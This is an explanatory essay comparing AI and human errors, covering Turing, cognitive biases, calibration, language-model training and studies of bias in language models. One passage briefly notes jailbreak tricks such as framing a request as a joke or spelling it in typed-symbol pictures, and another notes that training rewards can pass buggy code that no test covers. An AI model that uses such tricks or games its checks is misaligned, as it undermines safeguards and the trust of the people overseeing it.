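# Whether AI can reason and perceive with fewer flaws than people, and what that means for trusting it

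## The two claims and how AI systems are trained

Researchers in computer science, psychology and philosophy compare the mistakes of artificial intelligence (AI) systems with those of people. Most of this work concerns language models and systems that recognise what an image shows. Language models are neural networks that developers train first to continue text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. Much of the material these systems learn from came from people, including books, web pages, computer code, photo captions and ratings of earlier answers.

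A common claim is that AI repeats human flaws because developers make it from human material. Barolo (2026) comes close to this claim in *From Tokens To Agents*, a guide to language models for researchers. Barolo writes that a model can reproduce only the patterns in its training data, and that whatever is overrepresented in the training text becomes overrepresented in the output. We would then expect mistakes that are common in human writing to be common in the model's writing too. An equally common rival claim is that AI makes errors that no competent person would make.

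Neither claim settles how often AI systems go wrong, and they may become more accurate than the people they learned from. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suspected that AI models hallucinate (confidently state something false) less than humans do, but "in more surprising ways" (Business Today, 2025). He cited internal tests in which Claude 3.5, an older Anthropic model, beat people on factual quizzes. His company sells AI models, and a quiz is a narrow test, but he was right to separate how often a system errs from what kinds of errors it makes.

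Both matter for trust. Suppose a doctor checks an AI system's readings of medical scans. If the doctor and the system tend to misread the same scans, the check will catch few errors, however careful the doctor is. If they misread different scans, each can catch the other's errors, as long as someone can tell which reading is right. And if the system is right much more often than the doctor, it is unclear when, if ever, the doctor should overrule it.

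### Turing on machines that make mistakes

The question is older than any machine to which it could apply in practice. In *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, a talk to the London Mathematical Society, the mathematician Alan Turing (1947) described a computer he had designed but nobody had yet built. Near the end, he took up an objection to the idea of an intelligent machine. For certain systems of logic, no machine can correctly sort every formula into provable and unprovable, so a machine made for the job must sometimes fail to answer. The objection is that a human mathematician would look for new methods and eventually find an answer.

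Turing thought the comparison unfair. He argued that a machine could be allowed to give an occasional wrong answer instead of none. Mathematicians also make mistakes when they try new techniques, and we tend to overlook these and give the mathematicians another chance. "If a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent," he concluded, adding that the theorems place no limit on how much intelligence a machine might display if it makes no pretence at infallibility. His point concerns only machines that must never be wrong. It doesn't settle whether a fallible machine would make more or fewer errors than a person, or whether the two would err on the same questions.

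Both sides of the later dispute can find support in the lecture. Turing said that a machine must have contact with human beings so that it can adapt to their standards. He also imagined a machine that rewrites its own instructions, and compared it to a pupil who learns much from a master and adds much more by his own work.

Three years later Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by questioning both. Flawless arithmetic could give the machine away, so Turing said that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose. He also drew a still useful distinction between two kinds of error. "Errors of functioning" occur when a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine behave differently from how it was designed. "Errors of conclusion" can arise only when someone attaches a meaning to the output, and the output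 is false. A machine that repeatedly types "0 = 1" may be working exactly as designed. So may a machine that generalises from observed cases by a sensible method, which will sometimes produce a false result.

Most of the mistakes people complain about in language models are errors of conclusion, in which the hardware works and the program runs as written, but the output is false. Engineers cannot find these errors by inspecting the machine for faults, so someone has to check the output against the facts.

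### Where mistakes fall, and who catches them

Institutions have long had ways to prevent and catch human mistakes. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, point out how common these safeguards are in everyday life. Casinos rotate their dealers because dealers slip when they do one task for too long. Hospital staff write on the limb that needs the operation and count the instruments afterwards. Double-entry bookkeeping and appeal courts also guard against errors.

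These arrangements work because human mistakes are fairly predictable. Schneier and Sanders argue that people's mistakes come at the edges of their knowledge and cluster, so that one slip in calculus makes another likely. The mistakes also vary with tiredness and distraction, and they tend to come with a warning, since someone who is bad at calculus will often admit to not knowing the answer. Language models' mistakes, they argue, show none of these patterns. They are spread more evenly across topics, so a model may be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to state that cabbages eat goats, and its answers sound equally confident either way. A business that uses a model to plan a product therefore has to check the output for basic errors about what money is, as well as for errors about profit margins.

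Schneier and Sanders propose two remedies. The first is to train models to make more human-like mistakes, which existing safeguards would then catch. Developers could, for instance, penalise a model more heavily for errors that people find unintelligible. The second is to build new safeguards for the mistakes that models make. For example, people could ask a model the same question many times in slightly different words, which a human expert would not tolerate, and combine the answers.

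Averaging repeated judgements in this way reduces noise, which is error that varies from one occasion or judge to the next. It does not reduce systematic error, which goes in the same direction each time. Turing considered a related problem in 1947. He discussed estimating a computer's rounding errors by running a job several times with random rounding, and warned that such estimates leave much in doubt and give no guidance if the errors turn out to be intolerably large.

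Some of the strangest mistakes language models make are systematic. Until recently, many models could not count the letter r in "strawberry". Barolo attributes this failure to models receiving text as tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words, rather than letter by letter. The mistake is therefore predictable, though it looks random to people because they find spelling easier than calculus.

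*AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* is an essay that argues from examples, and it describes models from 2024 and the first days of 2025. Schneier and Sanders also give evidence that some AI mistakes resemble human ones. Small changes in the wording of a question can drastically change a model's answer, and pollsters see the same effect in people. Some tricks for getting a model to break its rules, such as saying the request is only a joke, resemble tricks people play on each other. Others work on models but would not fool a person, such as spelling out a dangerous request in pictures made of typed symbols.

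### Cognitive biases, illusions and calibration

One similarity to people that Schneier and Sanders mention is that AI systems tend to guess familiar place names, such as "America", when the question is about somewhere more exotic. They compare this with the availability heuristic, the human tendency to judge by whatever comes to mind first. Psychologists have catalogued many such tendencies as cognitive biases, which are tendencies to depart from a norm in a predictable direction. A norm is the standard used to measure a judgement, such as logic, probability theory or the true state of the world. Whether every such departure is a flaw is disputed.

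Anchoring is a simple case. If you ask some people whether a river is longer or shorter than 500 kilometres, and others whether it is longer or shorter than 5,000, those who heard the larger number tend to give larger estimates of its length, even when they know the number was picked at random.

To see how base-rate neglect works, suppose that one person in 1,000 has a certain illness, and that a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, on average, one will be ill and test positive, and about 50 will be healthy and test positive. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a 1 in 51 chance of being ill, or 2%. Many people put the chance at around 95% because they ignore the base rate, which is how rare the illness was to begin with.

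Perception has its own regular errors. In a perceptual illusion, what a person sees, hears or feels differs from what is there, in a way that most people share. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines have the same length, but one ends in arrowheads and the other in fins that open outwards. The line with the outward fins looks longer, even after you measure both.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answer is right. A well-calibrated forecaster who says "80% sure" on a hundred occasions is right on about eighty of them, and the same holds at every other level of confidence.

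We might want more than calibration from a judge. A model that gave every answer 90% confidence and was right nine times in ten would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help anyone find the wrong answers. People who complain that language models are equally confident when right and when wrong are mainly objecting to this inability to tell good answers from bad by the model's confidence.

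### How developers make a language model

Which human errors a model picks up, if any, depends on what each stage of its training rewards. Developers begin with a network whose parameters, the numbers that determine its output, are random, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) outlines. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, they feed it text and have it predict each token from the tokens before it. Each prediction is scored by −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. An automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the average score.

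The network is trained to predict whatever somebody wrote next. If a web page goes on to state a popular misconception, the network scores better for predicting the misconception than for predicting the truth.

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than ten trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) gives the same ranges for Claude Opus 5. Companies rarely publish the exact mixture of their training data, but some open projects do. Barolo reports that 85.3% of Dolma, an open collection of three trillion tokens, came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Human judgement enters the data through millions of authors and through the engineers who decide what to filter out. OpenAI also used its earlier models GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to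 generate part of the data for GPT-6 Astra, so the new model could pick up human errors that the earlier models had learned, as well as errors those models made themselves.

Pretraining produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with two older models. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through the later stages of training, answered in two sentences.

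Training on example answers accounts for part of that difference. Developers collect requests paired with good responses and continue the same next-token training on them. Whoever writes or selects the examples decides what counts as a good response.

People influence a model most directly through human feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual steps. The model produces several answers to one request, and people rank or compare them. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. In a common version, it gives each answer a score *r*, and the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)). This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when A scores two points higher. Finally, developers adjust the language model so that its answers score highly, usually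 with a penalty for differing too much from its starting version.

The reward model learns what raters like, and raters may like a confident, well-organised answer that is false. Lambert calls the reward model's signal a proxy at best and warns that developers can optimise a model too heavily for it. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that it pays crowd workers to choose between answers, among other tasks, and that it trains the model towards the values in a written constitution. Another language model can also replace the human raters. This is cheaper, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that the trained model may inherit the judging model's biases.

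With a checkable reward, a program rather than a rater judges each of the model's attempts at a task. A proof checker examines a proof, for example, or code has to pass its unit tests. Developers reinforce the attempts that pass, so a persuasive proof with a gap in it earns no reward. People still choose the tasks and write the tests, and code with a bug that no test covers earns the full reward. This training also depends on the earlier stages. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the method, stresses that it can only reinforce attempts the model already makes.

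The same method produces reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how such models learn, through reinforcement learning, to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. The steps are ordinary tokens that become part of the text from which the model predicts what comes next, so later steps can build on earlier results, including mistaken ones. When the reward depends only on the final answer, no person has to approve the intermediate steps.

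### How image systems differ

An image classifier is simpler. Developers collect pictures, people label each one, and the network learns to give that label a high probability out of a fixed list. It doesn't write text or reasoning. Human judgement enters through the list of categories and the labels. If a labeller mistakes a wolf for a husky, "husky" counts as the correct answer for that picture.

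A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. Typically, one part of the network turns the image into lists of numbers that the rest can process alongside the tokens of a question. The training data combines images with text. OpenAI lists captions and alt text, the short descriptions on web pages for readers who cannot see an image. Anthropic lists web pages in which text and images alternate, as well as preference data. What the model learns about a picture therefore depends partly on what people wrote about it, and few captions mention how many chairs are in the room or which of two lines is longer.

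## What counts as a flaw in reasoning or perception

One judge, human or machine, can be less flawed than another in at least four ways. It may make fewer or smaller errors. Its errors may lean less in one direction (less systematic error). Its stated confidence may more closely match how often it is right (better calibration). Its answers may also change less when irrelevant details change, such as the wording of a question or the order of the options.

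Accuracy, calibration and stability don't have to improve together. Suppose a forecaster predicts whether it will rain, is right on 60% of days and always claims to be 60% sure. A new system is right on 90% of days but always reports 99% confidence. It makes a quarter as many errors, yet it is worse calibrated. Judgments can also be stable but inaccurate. A doctor who tells every patient that nothing is wrong will miss every illness, even though the wording of a referral letter never changes the diagnosis.

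### Systematic error and noise

When judgements are numbers, we can work out exactly how much systematic error and noise each contribute. Let *t* be the true value and *m* the average of a judge's guesses. The mean squared error, which is the average squared distance between guess and truth, splits into two parts:

mean squared error = (*m* − *t*)² + average of (guess − *m*)²

If *m* is the average guess and *t* is the true value, the average squared error is the squared systematic error, (*m* − *t*)², plus the variance, which is the average of (guess − *m*)². Each error equals (guess − *m*) + (*m* − *t*), and squaring this sum gives the squares of both terms plus a cross term, 2(guess − *m*)(*m* − *t*). The cross term averages zero because the differences between the guesses and their average cancel out.

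Judge A always guesses 10 too high. Judge B is right on average, but B's guesses have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 10. Both have a mean squared error of 100. Averaging 25 independent guesses from the same judge divides the variance by 25 but doesn't change the systematic error, so A's mean squared error stays at 100 while B's falls to 4. Judge C guesses 5 too high on average, with a standard deviation of 5. C's mean squared error is lower than B's for a single guess (50 versus 100) but higher after averaging 25 (26 versus 4), so which judge is better depends on how many guesses are averaged.

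| Judge | Systematic error | Standard deviation | Mean squared error, one guess | Mean squared error, average of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 100 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 50 | 26 |

If you can ask for only one guess, C is the best judge, despite having more systematic error than B. B is much better if you can average 25 independent guesses, but averaging removes much less of the error if all 25 rely on the same misleading report.

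The same trade-off arises when a system learns from data. Fabi and Hagendorff (2022), in *Why we need biased AI*, give the example of fitting a straight line to a curved relationship. The line will be wrong in a consistent way. A more flexible model could follow the curve, but it may also fit random noise in the data and then predict new cases badly. With only a few data points, the line may predict new cases better.

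### Why every learner needs assumptions

"Bias" also has a neutral meaning in machine learning, where it refers to something every learner needs. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, defines this inductive bias as anything other than the data that influences the conclusion a system reaches.

Suppose mushrooms differ in three yes-or-no features, such as whether they have spots, which makes eight kinds. You know whether each of five kinds is poisonous, and want to predict the other three. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to label those three, all consistent with what you have seen. Each unknown kind is poisonous in four of these labellings and safe in the other four, so the data alone give you no reason to predict either. To make a prediction, you need an assumption, such as that similar mushrooms have similar effects.

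No assumption is best for every task either. Fabi and Hagendorff cite a mathematical result, the "no free lunch" theorem, to support this. An assumption that helps in worlds with one kind of regularity hurts in worlds with the opposite kind. We should therefore want a system whose assumptions suit the world it works in, rather than a system with no bias.

Some perceptual illusions come from assumptions that are usually right. A drawn disc that is light at the top and dark at the bottom looks like a bump, but if you turn the page upside down, it looks like a dent. The page is flat, so both impressions are wrong. The visual system treats light as coming from above, which it nearly always did for our ancestors. Without that assumption we would escape this illusion, but we often couldn't tell real bumps from dents by their shading.

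Judged on the drawing alone, this is a systematic error, but over all the scenes a person meets in a lifetime, the assumption prevents more errors than it causes. Whether it is a flaw depends on which cases we count. *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (1985), by the philosopher Stephen Stich, describes a toad that learns to avoid a noxious millipede after one bad experience, yet keeps swallowing small metal pellets that roll past until it is full of them. Stich argues that a strategy that usually gives true answers can still be irrational outside the setting that shaped it. This applies to any learner, including a machine that meets inputs unlike its training data.

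### The dispute over human irrationality

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky did much to make systematic human error a subject of research. One standard they used to identify errors was expected utility theory, under which a person should multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest total.

*Prospect Theory* (1979) describes an experiment in which 95 people imagined choosing between a certain 3,000 Israeli pounds (about a month's income for a typical family) and an 80% chance of 4,000. Most (80%) took the certain sum. The second problem differed only in that both probabilities were a quarter of what they had been. Offered a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% preferred the chance of 4,000.

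Let *u* be the value a person puts on a sum, with *u*(0) = 0. Choosing a certain 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000 implies that *u*(3,000) is more than 0.8 × *u*(4,000). Choosing a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000 implies that 0.2 × *u*(4,000) is more than 0.25 × *u*(3,000), so *u*(3,000) is less than 0.8 × *u*(4,000). No values fit both choices. More than half of the respondents made a pair of choices that violated expected utility theory.

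Logic is a less controversial norm than expected utility, but people violate it too. Stich describes the selection task, devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. People see four cards, each with one half masked, and must say which hidden halves they need to see to find out whether every card with a circle on the left also has one on the right. They need to see the hidden halves of the card that shows a circle on the left and the card that shows no circle on the right, because only those two could break the rule. In one group of 128 university students, five got it right. But when the rule was that a sealed envelope must carry a certain stamp, 22 of 24 people in one experiment answered correctly. Logic alone doesn't explain the improvement, since both problems have the same structure.

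The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981) that no experiment could show people to be fundamentally irrational. As Stich describes Cohen's view, our only evidence for the norms of reasoning is people's intuitions about which inferences are right. A theory of the norms and a psychological theory of people's underlying ability to reason both organize these intuitions in the same way, so the two theories must match. On this view, people's mistakes resemble slips of the tongue, which come from tiredness or inattention and don't show that the speaker lacks the grammar.

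Stich objects that reasoning ability may vary between people, as grammar does between languages. If it does, Cohen has to explain whose intuitions set the norm. Choosing the majority's would not help, because the majority may reason badly. Stich prefers to rely on experts in the relevant kind of reasoning. His objection is especially strong where a mistake has consequences that anyone can check. Stich reports that people given a personality profile often judge that the person is more likely to be a Republican lawyer than to be a lawyer. Anyone who bets on that basis will lose money in the long run, no matter how many people share the intuition.

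Another critic, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, argued that Kahneman and Tversky's experiments measured people against norms that were too narrow. According to Fabi and Hagendorff, he and others developed the view that heuristics, or mental shortcuts, exploit regularities in people's ordinary surroundings. Laboratory puzzles often remove those regularities, which makes the shortcuts look like defects. Gigerenzer's group also claims that shortcuts can be both quicker and more accurate than elaborate calculation.

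That is possible because a method's total error includes both systematic error and variance. A rule that uses only the most telling piece of evidence has some systematic error, but it varies little from one sample of experience to the next. It can beat a method that uses all the evidence when data are scarce or the future differs from the past. As relevant data accumulate, the variance of the method that uses everything shrinks, while the simple rule's systematic error remains, so Fabi and Hagendorff go too far when they deny any trade-off between accuracy and ignoring information. Gigerenzer's point is therefore strongest for people, who see few examples, and weaker for a machine with plenty of data about a stable problem.

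### Making the best use of limited time and computation

Thinking also takes time and effort, and *resource rationality* is an attempt to include them in the standard for good reasoning. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), a paper on reasoning in language models, describes the idea as treating a mind's limits as part of the problem it has to solve well. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) adds that the theory accounts for the time and effort of thinking directly in what the agent tries to maximise.

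Griffiths gives a formula. Ordinary decision theory tells you to choose the action with the highest expected utility. A resource-rational agent first chooses a computation *c*, meaning a way of thinking the problem through, so as to maximise

(expected utility of the action that looks best after *c*) − cost(*c*)

Suppose you must choose between two phone contracts, and picking the wrong one would cost you €20. A quick guess is right 70% of the time, for an expected loss of €6. Ten minutes of arithmetic would make you right 95% of the time and cut the expected loss to €1. If those ten minutes are worth more to you than the €5 you would save, guessing is the better choice, even though you will be wrong 30% of the time.

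Anchoring is sometimes an example of this. When people are asked what year George Washington first became president, they may start from 1776, when they know the American colonies declared independence, and adjust upwards. They typically stop at about 1786 or 1787, but the right answer is 1789. Their answers are systematically too early, but more thinking would make them only two or three years more accurate.

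A weakness of the theory is that researchers can rarely observe how much effort thinking takes. If they choose a value for that effort after seeing the behaviour, they can make almost any habit look optimal. In a fair test, they would predict how errors should change before giving people more time or a larger reward. Also, even the best judgement someone can make in ten seconds may be false, which matters most to anyone relying on it.

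### Griffiths's three human limits

If some human errors come from limited resources, machines with different resources should make different errors. Griffiths argues that three limits shape human intelligence. People have limited time, and so limited data, since nobody gets a million hours of experience. Their computation is limited to a single brain of fixed capacity, and their communication is limited because nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another.

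People learn from little data, so they need strong inductive biases that point towards the right answers. They also have limited computing power, so they break problems into parts. And because they can't copy what they know directly into other people's brains, they use language, teaching and institutions to pass it on.

A machine may face none of these limits. Griffiths calculates that someone speaking continuously would need more than 5,000 years to produce the 400 billion tokens used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Developers can often improve a system by giving it more data and computation instead of better assumptions, and they can copy what one system learns to another. Copying also carries over the first system's mistakes, so a thousand copies may be no better than one at detecting them.

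Griffiths uses Rubik's cube to show how extra computation changes the way a problem is solved. Mathematicians have used computers to show that no position needs more than 20 moves, but the shortest solutions are stored in an enormous lookup table. The fastest human solvers need about 50 moves and follow methods that fit in a short booklet, with intermediate goals such as finishing one side. Go experts have found some AI moves alien because they could not see what goal the moves served. An unfamiliar move may therefore be a better one, and someone who checks a machine by whether its steps look sensible could reject good work.

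Griffiths expects machines to resemble people more when they face the same limits. His example is a space probe that must act on its own, with little power and slow communication with Earth. Some of these limits may be hard to escape. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) argues that language models and people share certain biases because both process information in sequence, with limited access to what comes later. It also argues that removing such a bias exactly would take a number of steps that grows as a factorial, and the factorial of 10 is already more than 3.6 million. On this account, having far more computation than a brain would reduce the bias but not remove it.

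Griffiths's argument is about what a system needs to solve its problem, so it doesn't settle what the system will pick up from its training data. A language model's problem in pretraining is to predict text, and people with all three limits wrote nearly all of that text.

### Can a preference be an error?

Flaws are harder to identify in preferences than in answers to factual questions, where we can at least ask whether the answer is true. In another part of *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky told one group to imagine that they had received 1,000 pounds on top of whatever they owned. They could then take another 500 for certain or a 50% chance of another 1,000, and 84% took the certain 500. A different group imagined receiving 2,000 and had to choose between losing 500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing 1,000. In this group, 69% chose the gamble.

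Both groups face the same final outcomes. One option leaves a person 1,500 richer for certain, and the other gives equal chances of being 1,000 or 2,000 richer. Someone who cared only about final wealth would make the same choice in both cases. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) explain the switch by saying that people think of small sums as gains and losses, and rarely as changes to their total wealth.

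It is a separate question whether the switch is a mistake. The instructions in the 1979 experiments specified that there was no correct answer. But Tversky and Kahneman, in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), hold that rational choices should meet some elementary requirements of consistency. Avoiding risks with gains and seeking them with losses can also leave people with less money. Suppose someone chooses a certain gain of 450 over a 50% chance of gaining 1,000, then chooses a 50% chance of losing 1,000 over a certain loss of 500. They are equally likely to finish 450 ahead or 550 behind. With the two options they rejected, they would have been equally likely to finish 500 ahead or 500 behind, which is better by 50 in either case.

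This shows that the pair of choices is bad if the person wants only money. It doesn't show which choice was wrong. A person may also reasonably want to avoid the experience of losing, in which case having 1,500 after a loss is a different outcome from having 1,500 after a gain.

Other defences concern the wording. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that will save 200 of them for certain to one with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Preferences shift when the same programmes are described by how many will die. Mandel (2022) warns in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference* that we can't conclude anything about irrationality unless the two descriptions are equivalent. A reader might, for example, take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200. In *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*,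 Sher and McKenzie question whether a rational person must have complete preferences. If someone has no settled preference between saving some people for certain and gambling on saving everyone, the wording may affect their choice without contradicting anything they already preferred.

When a language model gives the usual human answers to such problems, whether it has made an error depends on how the same dispute is resolved. Either way, if its advice changes with the wording of the question, the user needs to know that before acting on it.

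### Evolution and true perception

The obvious standard for perception is whether it matches what is really there. Stich doubts that natural selection reliably favours true beliefs, though one might expect evolution to have made human perception close to accurate, since animals that see the world wrongly should tend to die. He describes experiments in which rats tasted a distinctive food and then became ill from radiation. After a single episode they avoided that taste, even when the radiation came up to 12 hours after the meal. He suspects that most illness among wild rats has nothing to do with distinctive food. If so, rats that avoid a taste after falling ill are usually wrong about the cause.

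A tendency that often leads to errors may still be worth having. Suppose one suspect food in ten is poisonous, and a rat loses 1 unit by avoiding a safe food and 100 by eating a poisonous one. A rat that avoids all suspect food is wrong nine times in ten but loses only 0.9 units on average, while a rat that eats all of it is wrong only one time in ten but loses 10.

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that evolution tuned perception to fitness, meaning survival and reproduction, and that we should not expect it to show us the world as it is. Imagine a creature that dies from too little or too much water, does best with a medium amount, and can have only two sensations. If one sensation means "less than half full" and the other "more than half full", they reflect the true order of the amounts but tell the creature little about what is good for it. If one means "a medium amount" and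 the other "too little or too much", the creature can act well, though it can't tell too little water from too much. Hoffman and his colleagues have compared such strategies in simulations and proved a theorem that the strategy tuned to fitness wins for most payoffs chosen at random. He compares perception to the icons on a computer screen, which help people use the machine by hiding how it works.

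Critics reply that payoffs in nature are not random and that animals use one perception for many purposes. An animal may want to drink from a pool today and wade across it tomorrow. If it sees how deep the water is, it can do both, but a sensation that means only "good to drink" is useless for wading. This is a serious problem for Hoffman's conclusion, because people constantly use their eyes for tasks their distant ancestors never faced, such as reading a medical scan. Another objection is that Hoffman relies on evolutionary theory, and biologists gathered the evidence for that theory with their own senses. He answers that his argument needs only the abstract mathematics of selection. But without that evidence, it is unclear why we should think the mathematics describes how people came to exist.

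We can set much of this aside when comparing people with machines. If a person and a machine both judge which of two lines is longer, we can check their answers with a ruler. The person or the machine may match the ruler more often, even if Hoffman is right about the ultimate nature of lines and rulers.

### Thorstad on apparent biases in language models

In *Cognitive bias in large language models*, the philosopher David Thorstad applies the defences of human reasoning to machines. He examines three claims that language models have human-like biases, and argues that the evidence for each is weaker than it looks. He counts something as a cognitive bias in a model if it would be one in a person, which lets him avoid deciding whether norms of rationality apply to models. All the models he discusses date from 2023 or earlier, but his arguments don't depend on their age.

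In Thorstad's simplest case, Ruixi Lin and Hwee Tou Ng trained GPT-3 to sort descriptions of drug pairs into five categories, one of which was "no interaction". They then replaced the medical terms with "N/A" and argued that an unbiased model, knowing nothing about the drugs, should choose each category 20% of the time. After training on the full set of examples, the model chose "no interaction" 72% of the time, which Lin and Ng called availability bias. But 85.2% of the dataset belonged to that category. Thorstad replies that a good reasoner with no other information should go by how common each category is. If anything, the model relied on this base rate too little. He is right, because Lin and Ng's standard would require the model to commit base-rate neglect.

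Thorstad's second case is anchoring. In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) put a tempting but incorrect solution before each programming problem they gave to Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. Codex became less accurate, and parts of the incorrect solution appeared in its answers. They report that it adjusted its output towards anchors. Thorstad objects that anchoring is a bias only if someone gives the anchor more weight than it deserves as evidence. The misleading code closely resembled a correct solution and often included its opening lines, and Codex had learned from prompts that were mostly meant to help. He concludes that Jones and Steinhardt would have to show that Codex relied on the code too much, and that they did not try to.

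Even if it was rational for the model to rely on the draft, the programs were still wrong. A programmer who pastes in a faulty draft needs to know that the model may copy the fault.

The third defence, of the selection task, is less convincing. Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model from 2022, often failed to pick the logically correct cards and tended to pick the same wrong card as people do. Thorstad draws on a theory by the psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater, in which people treat the rule as a claim about probabilities. For example, the rule might be that a card with an ace on one side has a two on the other, where one side in ten is an ace and one in ten is a two. Every two has an ace behind it if the rule holds, but only one two in ten does if aces and twos are unrelated, so you learn a lot by turning over a two. You learn less on average by turning over a seven, because you will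 probably not find an ace whether or not the rule holds.

That is sensible if the cards are a sample from a large pack. In the version Stich describes, however, the question was only about "these cards", and people had to answer it decisively. Some later uncovered a card that broke the rule, agreed that it did, and still insisted they had not needed to see it. That is hard to describe as good reasoning about probabilities. A better point in Thorstad's favour is that Chinchilla moved substantially towards the logical answers after five rounds of practice, which suggests that it had been treating the task differently and could do it the logical way.

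In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), a summary of an earlier version of the work, Thorstad accepts that language models showed real framing effects on the disease problem, and that these are undesirable. He also warns against judging a system by any single bias, because it may be biased in some respect and still be accurate, fast and robust. Reducing one fault can make another worse, as when a system becomes more accurate but less consistent.

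He also offers a general reason to think that many apparent biases are not mistakes. People and language models work so differently that, if both gave the same odd answer, a shared mistake would be more surprising than a sensible response to the problem. This argument is weaker than it would be if the models had arrived at their answers independently, because they learned from what people wrote and may have learned the mistake as well.

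## The argument that AI systems inherit human flaws

The argument that language models inherit human flaws has four steps:

1. Human text, labels and ratings contain systematic errors.
2. Training makes a model reproduce the patterns in its data.
3. Nothing later in training or use removes these errors.
4. Therefore, the model has human flaws.

Even if AI systems do inherit human flaws, a model could have every human bias at half the human strength, or it could have human flaws plus others that no person has.

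### Text that makes a mistake and text that corrects it

The argument works only if the errors people write down are systematic, because random slips by different writers largely cancel out over many examples. Base-rate neglect is systematic because, in cases like the medical test, it pushes every estimate upwards.

But human writing also includes logic textbooks, fact-checks and decades of research on bias. A forum post may contain an example of base-rate neglect, a psychology paper may report that most participants made the same error, and a statistics textbook may show the correct calculation. A model that learns to predict all of these learns the wrong answer, the name of the mistake and the right answer. We can't tell which answer it will give just from knowing that the error is in the data.

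Corrections don't always work, though. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models (trained them further) on documents about the singer Ed Sheeran winning the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. The documents repeatedly warned that the story was false, yet the models then answered a broad set of questions as if Sheeran had won. Specific corrections, such as the name of the real winner, helped only partly. Models trained on documents with such corrections still treated the false claims as true 39.9% of the time, averaged over six claims, according to a news report on the work, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*.

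The form of the correction seems to matter. *gabeorosan's shortform*, an informal follow-up on the forum LessWrong, found that models mostly ignored a plain statement that the document was false. They accepted the false claims significantly less when a credible expert denied them or when the document named a known fiction writer as its author.

These experiments used a narrow set of documents about invented events, whereas a common misconception appears in pretraining data alongside many pages that contradict it. Still, a model can apparently learn an error even from a text written to warn readers about it.

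### What a model learns by predicting text

Suppose that 60% of the texts that answer some question give a popular misconception and 40% give the truth. If a model gives the misconception probability *q*, its average pretraining score is

−0.6 log *q* − 0.4 log(1 − *q*)

The score is best when it is lowest, which happens at *q* = 0.6, so a perfectly trained model would repeat the misconception 60% of the time. If its developers set it to always output the most probable answer, it would repeat the misconception every time, even though only a modest majority of writers do.

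However, the probabilities depend on the preceding text. The truth may be more likely than the misconception after a page of careful medical prose, but less likely after a page of folk remedies. So the model learns which errors go with which kinds of text, and its answer can change with the wording of the question.

Users often get better answers from a model when they add "Let's think step by step". *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced "step by step" in the training text with an arbitrary phrase, "duck duck goose", to test how much such an instruction's effect depends on the text it appeared next to in training. The authors take the result as an early sign that these associations can shape an instruction's effect, apart from its meaning.

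The best-known test of whether models repeat popular errors is TruthfulQA, which researchers from Oxford University and OpenAI published in 2022. It has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. A question of this type might ask whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. *CHORD* (2026) explains that each question comes with lists of correct and incorrect answers, and a model passes if its answer means the same as a correct answer and doesn't match a known incorrect one. People worried at the time that bigger models might do worse, since they are better at predicting what people write. *EdgeJury* (2026) cites results showing that larger models are not automatically more truthful.

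GPT-4, from 2023, still gave confident wrong answers to a substantial portion of questions about popular misconceptions, according to *The Polite Liar* (2025). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that frontier models now hallucinate less, but this is only indirect evidence about popular misconceptions, because hallucinations also include invented citations and other errors that nobody ever wrote down. *EdgeJury*, which concerns small models, still describes misconception questions as challenging, particularly for models that cannot look things up.

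### Tracing biases to pretraining

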